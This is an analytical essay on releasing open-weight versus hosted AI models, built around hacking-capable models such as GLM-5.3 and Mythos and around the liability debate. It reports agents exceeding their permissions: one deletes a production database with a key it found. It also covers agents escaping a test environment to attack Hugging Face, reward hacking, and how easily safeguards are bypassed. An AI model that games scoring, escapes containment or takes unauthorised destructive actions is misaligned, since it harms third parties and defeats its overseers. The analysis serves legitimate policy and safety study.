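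Comparing open weights with hosted access also requires knowing how often a hosted model's safeguards stop someone. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* cites tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. A novice is presumably less successful, and a company may notice the failed attempts and close the account. No trial has yet compared novices using an open-weight model with novices using a fully protected hosted one, although developers need that comparison when deciding whether to publish a model's weights.

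### Dual use and the balance of harm

Someone who believes that technology is neutral can accept all of this evidence. But the fact that a model can be used for both good and harm does not mean that its benefits and harms are equal.

The balance of benefit and harm varies a lot between abilities. People often misuse a model's writing, but most people who want help with an email are honest, and one bad message usually does limited damage. Attackers and defenders want the same information about software flaws, so much depends on who acts on it first. Far fewer people have an honest reason to design a pathogen, and one success could kill so many people that even a tiny chance of it makes the expected harm large.

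A single model can have all three abilities, so calling it neutral hides the differences between them. The developer can also change the balance of these abilities before release. Tse and colleagues cite recent studies in which researchers removed hazardous material from the training data. These models were much harder to retrain for harm than models with safeguards added later, and removing the material did not hurt their performance on unrelated tasks. The method is incomplete, because a user can still supply the missing information. But where it works, a developer can publish a model that writes and translates just as well but contains much less information about pathogens.

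## What did the release of models that can hack show?

Hacking skills are harder to leave out of a model than knowledge of pathogens, because defenders, like attackers, need to find vulnerabilities and write exploits. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what its makers never intended, and an exploit is a program that uses the flaw.

In 2026 two companies released models of roughly equal hacking skill in opposite ways. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders in April. The Chinese developer Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3 in August and published its weights about two weeks later. No other pair of releases comes as close to testing whether it helps to restrict a model in addition to restricting its users. The test is imperfect because the open release came after defenders had had months to prepare.

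### Anthropic's restricted release

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. It withheld the model from commercial release and launched Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive use (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) later explained why in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They call Mythos Preview the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Anthropic expected many other models to gain this ability because AI was improving so quickly, and it wanted defenders to have a head start. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

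This reasoning takes for granted that the ability will spread. Anthropic was trying to influence who got it first.

The 10,000 vulnerabilities have been found but not necessarily repaired, and the partners might have found some of them with other tools. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted in June that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without such models, and that the security firm Aisle claimed to outperform Mythos in several tests.

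A restricted release also leaves out most of the people who have something to defend. Anthropic partly dealt with this in its next generation of models. It sold Claude Fable 5 with safeguards against hacking, and gave Mythos 5, a version without them, only to organisations it had vetted. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI also makes organisations register before they can use its best models for cybersecurity work.

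### Z.ai's delayed release

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Only selected security partners could use the model in the meantime. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had deliberately trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, so the skill was not just a by-product of learning to write code.

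Z.ai had a good case that GLM-5.3 could help defenders. The company reported that the model had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, 1,097 of them of medium or high severity. Some were about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) called GLM-5.3 a possible gift to companies that want a cheaper way to check their systems.

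A researcher at Concordia AI thought Z.ai was the first Chinese laboratory to publicly give safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights. Concordia had written a risk framework with Z.ai earlier that year, so it was not a detached observer, but the decision was still unusual. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), Z.ai said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. A private copy of the model keeps only the protection from training, because the screening and monitoring systems are separate from the weights.

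Z.ai said it would reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters at the time. It then published the weights under the MIT licence, which allows any use. Once anyone can run a model, its developer can reserve a function only by removing it from the public version, and later tests of the published weights give little sign that Z.ai did so.

Neither company followed the policy claim that restrictions should apply to harmful uses and not to models or their release. Following it literally would have meant publishing immediately and relying on the police to deal with hackers. Z.ai thought the model's abilities justified a two-week delay, and Anthropic thought they justified keeping the weights private indefinitely.

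### How similar were the models?

In September, Anthropic tested how often GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview could develop a working attack on vulnerable software. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). The difference is small enough to be chance.

Mythos Preview was no longer Anthropic's best model by then, and GLM-5.3 was well behind the leaders on other tests. The table gives the main results. Z.ai reported the second, third and fourth rows itself, and the last row comes from Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models.

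| Test | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Working attacks, Anthropic's test | 50 of 410 | Mythos Preview: 56 |
| ExploitBench, a test of exploit-writing | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks finished in two hours | 105 | Mythos 5: 181 |
| The same, in six hours | 130 | Mythos 5: 247 |
| Simulated attacks with many stages, completed at least once | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, on a similar but not identical test |

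With four more hours, Mythos 5 completed 66 more tasks, compared with 25 for GLM-5.3, so a short test would understate the gap between them.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed GLM-5.3 separately and published its results on 17 September. It found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and estimated that it was about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months, as Barry explains in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The two estimates use different sets of tests, and either is compatible with Anthropic's result, since Mythos Preview was about five months old when Anthropic made the comparison.

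Open-weight models had also improved very fast. CAISI had judged Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, about as good at hacking as a closed model from February. CAISI scored Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, at 32% on ExploitBench. Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3, which is a large step up even if its testing differed somewhat from CAISI's.

Results on finding flaws need more caution than results on exploiting them. Irregular planted vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model had memorised during training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Remembering the original code makes it easier for a model to notice a planted change, but gives it no such advantage with a flaw that was there from the beginning. Irregular had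 seen the same thing in closed models, so this is more a reason to distrust the tests than to think GLM-5.3 was unusually weak.

The models differed far more in their safeguards than in their skill. Fasano and colleagues found that simple methods got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same methods failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits from this comparison, but it is consistent with Irregular's tests, in which GLM-5.3 refused none of the 13 attack scenarios.

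This finding is better evidence of how much care Z.ai took than of how dangerous the published weights are. A skilled group can strip the refusals from any open-weight model, so better refusals would mainly have stopped casual users and people using Z.ai's own service. Z.ai could have prevented more misuse by training the model less on hacking or by keeping the weights private, but either choice would have made the model less useful to defenders.

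### The time between a fix and an update

Finding a software flaw protects people only once the fix reaches their computers. Open-source developers often publish the corrected code before they send it to users as an update. An attacker who reads the fix can learn what the flaw was while most people are still running the old version. Security experts call this delay the patch gap.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether GLM-5.3 could do this. Epoch AI gave the model only information that was public when each version of the Firefox browser came out. The model built working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. The attacks could have stolen files from a person who visited a web page, even if they didn't click on or download anything. Firefox has about 200 million users.

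Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers allowed 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took 12. They never triggered a refusal or a block from Z.ai or the other companies they used to run the model.

The researchers meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but only the last stage of their work fits that description. They spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including experiments and a realistic offline copy of the setting. A beginner with $1,000 could not have repeated the work from scratch, but a criminal group could spend the larger sum once and then attack each new version for $1,000.

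The model failed against Google's Chrome browser, though Epoch AI spent about another $100,000 on the attempt. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also needed a second, previously unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, Firefox's maker, which fixed it in the 27 October release. The experiment thus demonstrated an attack but also made Firefox safer, which shows that such a model can have mixed effects. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers or defenders more overall.

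### Lambert's argument, before and after October

Nathan Lambert, who builds and advocates open models, doubted the alarm about Mythos from the start. But even in April, in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he admitted that an open-weight model with Mythos's abilities was a more nuanced case than earlier scares. He had found the fears about GPT-4 more hypothetical.

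On 6 October Lambert went further and argued that an open-weight Mythos in April would have been "fine". He pointed out that people had described Mythos as a new class of weapon that would destabilise society in the wrong hands. GLM-5.3 had since reached the same level of ability and anyone could download it, yet after more than a month there was little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that an accidental release of Mythos's weights would have led to more security incidents and been bad for society, but would have looked like an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in risk. He added that his opponents had in effect made a testable prediction, and he thought the evidence was going against them.

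The argument deserves credit for naming a test, but it is weak where it uses what happened in September to draw conclusions about April. By the time GLM-5.3's weights were public, Glasswing's partners had spent almost five months searching critical software for vulnerabilities, and everyone else had been warned. If there was little damage in September, that may be because the restricted release worked. The calm after GPT-2's release was easier to interpret, because that model was too unreliable to be of much use to propagandists, whereas GLM-5.3 was clearly capable of hacking.

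Later in October, there was a flood of critical vulnerability disclosures that some people called "Black October". One vulnerability, known as PHP2Shell, affected PHP, a language that many websites run on. Others affected GitLab, a service where programmers store code. Reported hacks also rose, and the Wall Street Journal wrote that the specialists who respond to them were under strain.

Lambert (2026) revisited his claim on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, first checking whether anyone had really predicted a disaster. The podcaster Rob Wiblin had said in April that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster", and Anthropic had written that the fallout from the spread of such abilities "could be severe". Lambert thought both exaggerated. He was less critical of the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who had predicted chaos because attackers would be able to exploit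 unrepaired flaws in nearly all software. Lambert wrote that the chaos had so far been confined to people who run large digital products, though that could change.

He then said he largely stood by what he had written, "but I'm nervous about it", because he is not a security expert and there is a fine line between technology companies having to work extra hard and public infrastructure going down. He used Epoch AI's Firefox attack to explain why he had not changed his view more. The exploit alone harms nobody, because a criminal must also set up a website and get people to visit it, and could fail at either step.

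He withdrew the word "fine". He now expected an expensive change in how the whole industry works with software, and thought he should have given more credit to the safety researchers who had described this reasonably. He wrote that people who already expected trouble from AI might call such a change fine, but others would find the word too mild.

This makes his position more accurate and harder to test. If "fine" can include a damaging period of turbulence, and "severe" can mean almost anything short of collapse, the two sides may be predicting the same events. Forecasts of how many hospitals attackers will shut down in a year, or how much money they will steal, would distinguish the two positions better.

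Lambert's claim also doesn't imply that Anthropic should have published Mythos. He accepted that a leak would have been bad for society, though not catastrophic. A developer choosing between two forms of release needs to know which is better, and one that wouldn't be catastrophic could still be the worse choice.

### Disclosures and damage

A disclosure is an announcement that software has a flaw, usually with a fix. A rise in disclosures can mean that defenders are working through a backlog, which is roughly what Glasswing was meant to achieve. Lambert reads the strain on responders partly as a sign that the system is working. But each disclosure also gives attackers a hint, as the Firefox study found, and the more fixes there are to install, the more likely someone is to fall behind. So we can't tell from the October figures whether people were safer or less safe than in September.

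Showing that these models caused damage requires separate evidence. In late October, *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026) included an update from the threat analyst John Hultquist that the PHP flaw had not yet caused a disaster. It also linked to a report on a 21 October security incident at LiteLLM, whose software connects other programs to AI models.

In his 30 October post, Lambert also mentioned the apparent theft of billions in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. He warned against concluding much from it, because cryptocurrency companies have a very long history of being hacked. The news came two months after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, but the timing alone doesn't show that the model was involved.

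Blanco, citing Lambert, reported no serious attacks that anyone had publicly blamed on GLM-5.3 up to 6 October. This covers less than six weeks after the weights came out, and criminals need time to turn a model into a working operation.

A longer record might not help much, because investigators are much less likely to identify a privately run model. Anthropic could describe an espionage campaign that used its hosted model because it could examine the accounts involved. No company has such records for a private copy of GLM-5.3, and investigators can't rely on an exploit to show which model wrote it. Known cases of AI-assisted hacking will therefore be skewed towards hosted models, even if attackers prefer open ones.

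Total damage is a better measure because it doesn't depend on knowing which model the attackers used. But closed models, more skilled criminals and more valuable targets can all raise it at the same time.

### Saxe's case for wide access

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) gives the fullest argument that wide access favours defenders. He thinks releasing a new hacking ability isn't obviously bad, because the effect depends on who adopts it and how fast. He argues that defenders far outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. Defenders also have a strong reason to adopt AI quickly because they are currently losing. Skilled attackers have less to gain, in his view, because they can already break into any organisation they want.

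He adds that AI able to write deceptive messages had been available for years without transforming crime. Reports from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Britain's cybersecurity agency mostly described criminals doing familiar things somewhat better.

Saxe wrote this on 1 July, before GLM-5.3, but he thought open models could do harm. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he described how criminals could use a private model to direct teams of hacking agents. He concluded that defenders should concentrate on using AI better than attackers do, because restriction was bound to fail.

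Saxe's proposals treat the two forms of release differently. He wants the best hacking abilities to be widely available in hosted models, where companies can watch for abuse and respond quickly, and he expects attackers to avoid these models as a result. Anthropic took a similar approach, and the main difference is that Saxe would give more defenders access. The Hugging Face break-in supports his position, because closed models' filters hindered the investigators.

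He accepts that publishing weights gives attackers more ability "in the shadows", but he fears that if American laboratories stop publishing, much of the democratic world will run on Chinese models, which will carry out commands on its most important computers. He considers that risk much larger. His argument is about dependence on a foreign power, so it would make sense even if every model were a dangerous weapon. It only requires American companies to publish open models good enough that people choose them over Chinese ones, not the models that are best at hacking, though it may be difficult to train a model that is excellent at programming but poor at hacking.

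Saxe's case is weakest where it assumes that defenders will adopt AI quickly. His own list of the problems that let attackers in includes outdated software with known flaws, administrators' login pages exposed to the internet, and accounts without a second check on the user's identity. Organisations can find these problems without an advanced model and have known about them for years without fixing them, so a better tool for finding flaws will not by itself make them act faster.

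The comparison with deceptive messages is also less reassuring than it seems. Fraudulent emails were easy to write before AI, so the new tools saved criminals little effort. A working attack on a modern browser used to require rare expertise. If Morrow is right that more people are tempted to do something when it gets easier, AI should increase browser attacks more than it increased fraudulent emails. Saxe is probably right that elite teams gain little, but most of the new attackers will come from outside those teams.

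### What a few months are worth

A Lawfare article in June similarly argued that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a Mythos-level model on their desk. It called the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". The ability spread to GLM-5.3 within five months, which supports this forecast. But preparing takes time, and a temporary restriction provides it. For example, defenders can repair a flaw in May, before attackers get their model in September.

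An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a model of a certain ability can find 10,000 serious flaws in common software, and defenders who have it repair 1,500 a month. Count one flaw that is open to attackers for one month as one unit of exposure. The number of flaws falls steadily to zero, so on average half of the remaining ones are open during the clean-up, which gives

exposure = (flaws left when attackers get the model)² ÷ (2 × repairs per month).

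| Defenders' head start | Flaws left when attackers get the model | Months until defenders repair the last one | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 6.7 | 33,300 |
| Two weeks | 9,250 | 6.2 | 28,500 |
| Five months | 2,500 | 1.7 | 2,100 |

A five-month delay removes three-quarters of the flaws but about 94% of the exposure, because attackers have fewer flaws to use and less time to use them. A two-week delay removes only about 14% of the exposure. Attackers end up with the same model in every row.

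The example simplifies by assuming that repairs reach users immediately, that nobody writes new flaws, and that attackers have no other way to find the old ones. It also assumes that the restriction doesn't slow repairs, and Saxe's objection is strongest against this assumption. If wide access let defenders repair 6,000 flaws a month instead of 1,500, the exposure with no head start would be about 8,300, a quarter of the figure in the first row. That is still worse than five months of restricted access. At 24,000 repairs a month, releasing the model to everyone at once would do as well as the five-month restriction. The choice therefore depends on how many more repairs wide access would bring, which Glasswing's count of flaws found does not measure.

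Hosted access can provide some of both benefits, since a developer can admit more defenders each month while keeping the weights private. The developer can also change its plans if the repairs go slowly. Publishing the weights ends the head start for everyone, including defenders who never had access to the restricted model.

Closed models' lead over open ones may be shrinking. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* put the general lag at about six months and predicted it would last, which would give the world that long to prepare for each new danger. In hacking, the recent lag was four to seven months, down from the six to ten months that UK AISI had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, planned to publish the weights of a successor by 4 November, and Epoch AI thought early results suggested it might be stronger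 than GLM-5.3 at hacking.

A shorter lead makes faster fixes more urgent. Epoch AI advises software makers to keep a fix private until they can release it, and to move fixes from test versions to the public version faster. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but GLM-5.3's fastest attack took half a day.

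## Does the argument apply to a model that acts on its own?

The first step of the use-not-tool argument is that the user decides whether a model serves a good or a bad purpose. A criminal who attacks Firefox with GLM-5.3 has made that decision. But companies now also offer models as agents, which take a goal and work towards it for hours or days by running commands, reading the results and choosing what to do next. The model picks most of the steps towards the user's goal, so when one of those steps is harmful, it is less obvious that the user chose it.

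### What the user asked for

Some users intend the harm, as did the spies who used Anthropic's hosted model to break into other people's systems. They were no less guilty because a model did part of the work. The argument that blame lies with the use and not the tool is as strong here as it is for a forger, and it has the same weakness, since the developer may also be to blame.

Other users want something harmless but are careless about how the agent gets it. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes car rental software. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was working on a practice copy of the company's system when it hit a problem with login details. It found a key to the company's cloud storage in an unrelated file and used it to delete a volume that held the real database. Nobody had asked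 it to do that, but somebody had left a powerful key where the agent could read it. PocketOS resembles the quarry manager who left explosives beside a footpath, except that it was also the victim. A human programmer would probably have asked before deleting anything, so the agent's developers bear some responsibility too.

Sometimes a user sets a legitimate task with sensible limits, and the agent still does harm. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) discusses three incidents from that summer in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic took actions against real systems that nobody had specifically authorised. If a user neither chose the harm nor made it likely, there is very little reason to hold the user alone responsible for it.

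It can be hard to tell bad luck from carelessness, even afterwards. People still disagree about which explains the best-documented incident of 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public, and of a research model that it did not intend to release. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a specific software flaw to reach a hidden piece of text. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran tens of thousands of agents in an environment designed to keep them off the internet and apart from each other.

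According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), no model has solved 198 of the tasks, and some of these are probably impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages through a channel OpenAI had never meant them to have, and roughly 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. By 13 July they had entered parts of its live systems and downloaded four private collections of code.

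OpenAI had received warnings. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to discover agents misbehaving in an earlier run of the same test, but the staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken over an internal system. OpenAI made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet the next day. OpenAI says it detected the new activity on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

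### Why the agents joined the attack

OpenAI let two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine the agents' records over six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discusses the agents' "motives", meaning the reasons in the text a model writes while working out its next step. The table covers 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, most of which gave several reasons.

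| Reason in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about how the test was scored, or access to the scoring program | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program that the agent had to attack | 25 |
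| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn about the scoring, and about 30 to find solutions. In their reasoning, the agents assumed that a program would check how they had obtained the hidden text, and they were looking for a way to fool it. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

METR used AI models to sort the reasons and had no time to check the results carefully, so the numbers are rough. A model's written reasoning may also leave out some of what led to its behaviour. But METR found no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was a legitimate part of the task, and many agents noted that it was out of bounds. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

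A few agents behaved better. One declined to join because the activity was malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher. But more than 90% of the agents already using the message channel joined the attack. METR's search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six examples of an agent considering whether to alert a human.

Nobody had asked for the attack, and OpenAI had instructed the agents to use only the specified flaw. But OpenAI had asked for a good score, and the attack was a means to get one.

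### California's suit

Even someone who thinks only users are responsible would have to blame OpenAI for the break-in, because OpenAI was the user. It built the models, chose the tasks and ran the agents on its own systems.

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, it alleges, OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls, and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint relies on California's laws against public nuisances and unfair business practices. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*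 (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. That may be true, but it does little to answer the charge of foreseeability, since a problem the whole industry knows about is easier to foresee. The warnings in June and early July also help the state's case. OpenAI's best defence is probably that its leaders had not understood what those warnings meant, as its technical report suggests. A court would then have to decide whether they should have understood.

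The complaint dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction. But it also describes OpenAI's models as unpredictable and often deceptive. Its case depends on this description, because the company could have foreseen the attack only if it knew how its models tended to behave. Unlike a hammer, a model with these tendencies needs to be tested in an isolated environment.

### Bad security or a bad model?

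Several commentators share the state's dislike of the word "rogue". Salvaggio (2026), in *Models Don't Go Rogue*, points out that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards, set impossible tasks and left a route to the internet. He calls the result "Less 'rogue,' more 'off leash.'" He adds that 1,200 agents are really one model run 1,200 times, so they may just repeat the same mistake. (Strictly speaking there were two models, but METR attributes about 95% of the agents to the research model.)

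Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, blames faulty testing environments for the recent failures at OpenAI and Anthropic, and argues that years-old cybersecurity standards would have prevented them. He suggests that Congress could require companies to report such incidents.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in 2024 that safety is not a property of models. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they agree that OpenAI took too few precautions and that known methods would have prevented the break-in. But they consider the control of agents a new and unsolved problem that 30-year-old security methods alone won't solve. They expect today's methods to fall behind unless companies change how they are run and invest in better methods. They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

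Thallam seems right about July. No standard can list in advance the previously unknown flaws that the agents exploited, but ordinary security practice calls for several independent barriers, so that one such flaw is not enough to get through. It also calls for staff to act on alerts. Kapoor and Narayanan's caution applies more to future agents, which may find ways through several barriers at once.

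Salvaggio, Thallam, and Kapoor and Narayanan all hold people responsible, but they blame the company that built the models and ran the test rather than an end user. Kapoor and Narayanan also want lawmakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. Salvaggio uses the idea that a model is only a machine to direct attention back to the developer, whereas Stability AI and xAI used it to direct attention away from themselves and towards their users.

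Companies can now use the opposite idea, that the model acted by itself, as their excuse. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) warns that investigators who focus on the model's behaviour and neglect management's decisions risk "building the company's defense for it". An article in Lawfare noted that OpenAI's first account of the incident did not describe it as negligence. According to Brinsa, Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, also refuses to treat agents as independent actors.

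Many safety researchers think that better security would not solve the main problem. A stronger test environment would have protected Hugging Face, but the agents would presumably still have tried to get out. METR wants independent researchers to investigate how such motives arise in training, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The commentary *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* complains that OpenAI considers the problem "mostly prosaic" and that its report contains almost none of the models' reasoning. Companies also sell agents that work outside any sealed environment, on customers' real files and accounts, as at PocketOS.

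Salvaggio's remark about one model run many times supports the safety researchers' case more than his own, because if hundreds of runs of the same model end in the same misconduct, the model has a tendency towards it. This doesn't excuse OpenAI, which trained the model. The main disagreement is about what to fix. Kapoor and Narayanan expect extra spending on controls around agents to help more than extra spending on alignment, which means training models to have the aims their developers intend. Many safety researchers expect controls to fail as agents become more capable and better at hiding their reasoning.

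### Who pays if nobody was careless?

Responsibility is harder to assign if a developer takes every reasonable precaution and an agent still breaks into somebody's system, because a victim suing for negligence has to show that someone was careless. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with qualifications, as the law for developing and releasing foundation models. AI's complexity need not make carelessness impossible to prove. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior says a court can infer fault without studying the software when a self-driving car runs a red light.

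If control really is unsolved, though, some victims will be unable to sue for negligence because nobody was careless. Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* proposes using the rule that many courts apply to blasting with explosives, which makes whoever does the blasting pay for the damage, however careful they were. The company hosting a model and the model's user might each be liable for the whole loss.

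This would compensate victims, but it could be harsh on users. Suppose a small firm asks a hosted agent to sort its invoices, and the agent breaks into a supplier's account to find a missing one. The firm could hardly have predicted this, and it can't retrain the model. A rule modelled on British law for self-driving cars would protect the firm instead. The think tank interface explains that this law protects people who have no effective control over the car, and makes the manufacturer or software developer answer for how it drives. Lior thinks leading laboratories are often best placed to bear the primary responsibility, and companies that deploy a model should share it when their own choices contribute to the harm. On that view, PocketOS would bear part of its loss, but the firm with the invoices would not be responsible for the break-in.

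### Propensities and the neutrality of models

The neutrality argument is most plausible for an object that does nothing until somebody picks it up. An agent that works unattended for days has propensities, meaning what it tends to do when it has a choice, as distinct from what it can do. Models with similar skills can have very different propensities. For example, GLM-5.3 was about as good as Claude Mythos Preview at developing attacks, but its refusals were much weaker.

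Developers create many propensities on purpose. They train models to refuse some requests and comply with others. They also train them to persist at difficult tasks, because an agent that gives up easily is of little use. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If cheating gets a high score, the procedure strengthens the tendency to cheat.

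OpenAI found that this had happened to the models behind the break-in. During training, one agent had to rebuild a piece of software without seeing the original. It got hold of the original, copied it exactly and received a reward. Another had to set the time on a post in a practice social network that offered no such setting, so it took control of the underlying machine to change the time. It was rewarded too, which made similar behaviour more likely. Cheating increased over the training runs that OpenAI reviewed, and in one of them so did attempts to exploit the surrounding systems. OpenAI did not compare the model with one trained on the same tasks without these rewards, so its review cannot show how much of the July behaviour the rewards caused.

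The agents' persistence made them more useful but also more dangerous. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed in their messages, and agents with more time to reason were more likely to take part.

The developer can also change a model's behaviour without retraining it. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked systems outside its task. In preliminary tests, the rate fell by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI's customers get. This result is reassuring about OpenAI's hosted products, but anyone who has such a model's weights could run it without those protections.

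These findings are awkward for the value-neutrality thesis. Joseph Pitt thinks that values belong to engineers and never to what they build. If an engineer trains a model to refuse to help with fraud, Pitt could say that the value is the engineer's. But no engineer at OpenAI wanted agents to attack Hugging Face, so if the tendency to do so reflected a value, it was not the engineers' value. Pitt would have to call the tendency a mere fault, like a car's pull to the left.

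Boaz Miller defines a value more broadly, as any basis for ranking states of affairs, which makes that answer harder to accept. Training with scores produces something of this kind, and the agents that joined the attack acted as if a better score ranked above staying within the rules. Researchers can also detect a model's propensity by running it many times and counting what it does, so they can answer Pitt's challenge to find the values better for a model than for a bridge. Pitt can still insist that a value must be an endorsement and that a model endorses nothing. He can then keep his thesis, but it leaves out much of what people want to know about an agent before they give it access to their files.

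A better reply for a defender of neutrality is that a disposition is a design feature, like the safety catch on a gun. The manufacturer deliberately fits the catch to make the gun less likely to fire, but nobody concludes that the gun values human life. Trained refusals resemble a safety catch quite closely, since they block something the owner may want to do and the owner of an open-weight model can remove them. Persistence is less like a safety catch, because a catch only blocks or allows a shot, whereas a persistent agent selects among many actions according to how well each serves its goal, including actions its developer never thought of.

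Even if the comparison holds, the reply defends only the moral claim that models have no values, not the claim that users alone are responsible. People expect a gun manufacturer to fit a safety catch that works. If a gun goes off because somebody bumped into a table, they blame the manufacturer, or perhaps the owner who left it loaded, rather than look for someone who meant to shoot.

Salvaggio's phrase "off leash" suggests a comparison with dogs, which may fit agents better than the comparison with guns. A dog's owner is usually responsible if it bites someone, and is more to blame if they ignored signs that it was dangerous. We can judge this without deciding whether dogs have values. The same reasoning could apply to published weights. Someone who downloads a model and trains it to attack strangers is mostly to blame for what it does. But if they run the model unchanged and the developer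 never warned them how it tends to behave, they have a good complaint against the developer.

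## How should developers decide which models to release?

In January 2025 DeepSeek published its R1 model under a licence that lets people do anything with it. On 3 December 2026 the company issued a 12-page summary of a new risk policy, under which each model must qualify for release and the company may withhold the weights of some later ones. DeepSeek still intends to publish most of its models.

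### DeepSeek's three tiers

The policy covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation (such as deceiving people on a large scale), and loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. In *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, the Beijing News reporter 赵 (2026) lists some of the policy's examples, including models that copy themselves, resist changes to their goals or seek power.

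In each area, DeepSeek compares the new model with the strongest model anyone can download and with the world's leading hosted models. The table is based on Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*.

| Tier | The model's ability in one risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety assessment |
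| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading hosted models | A red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
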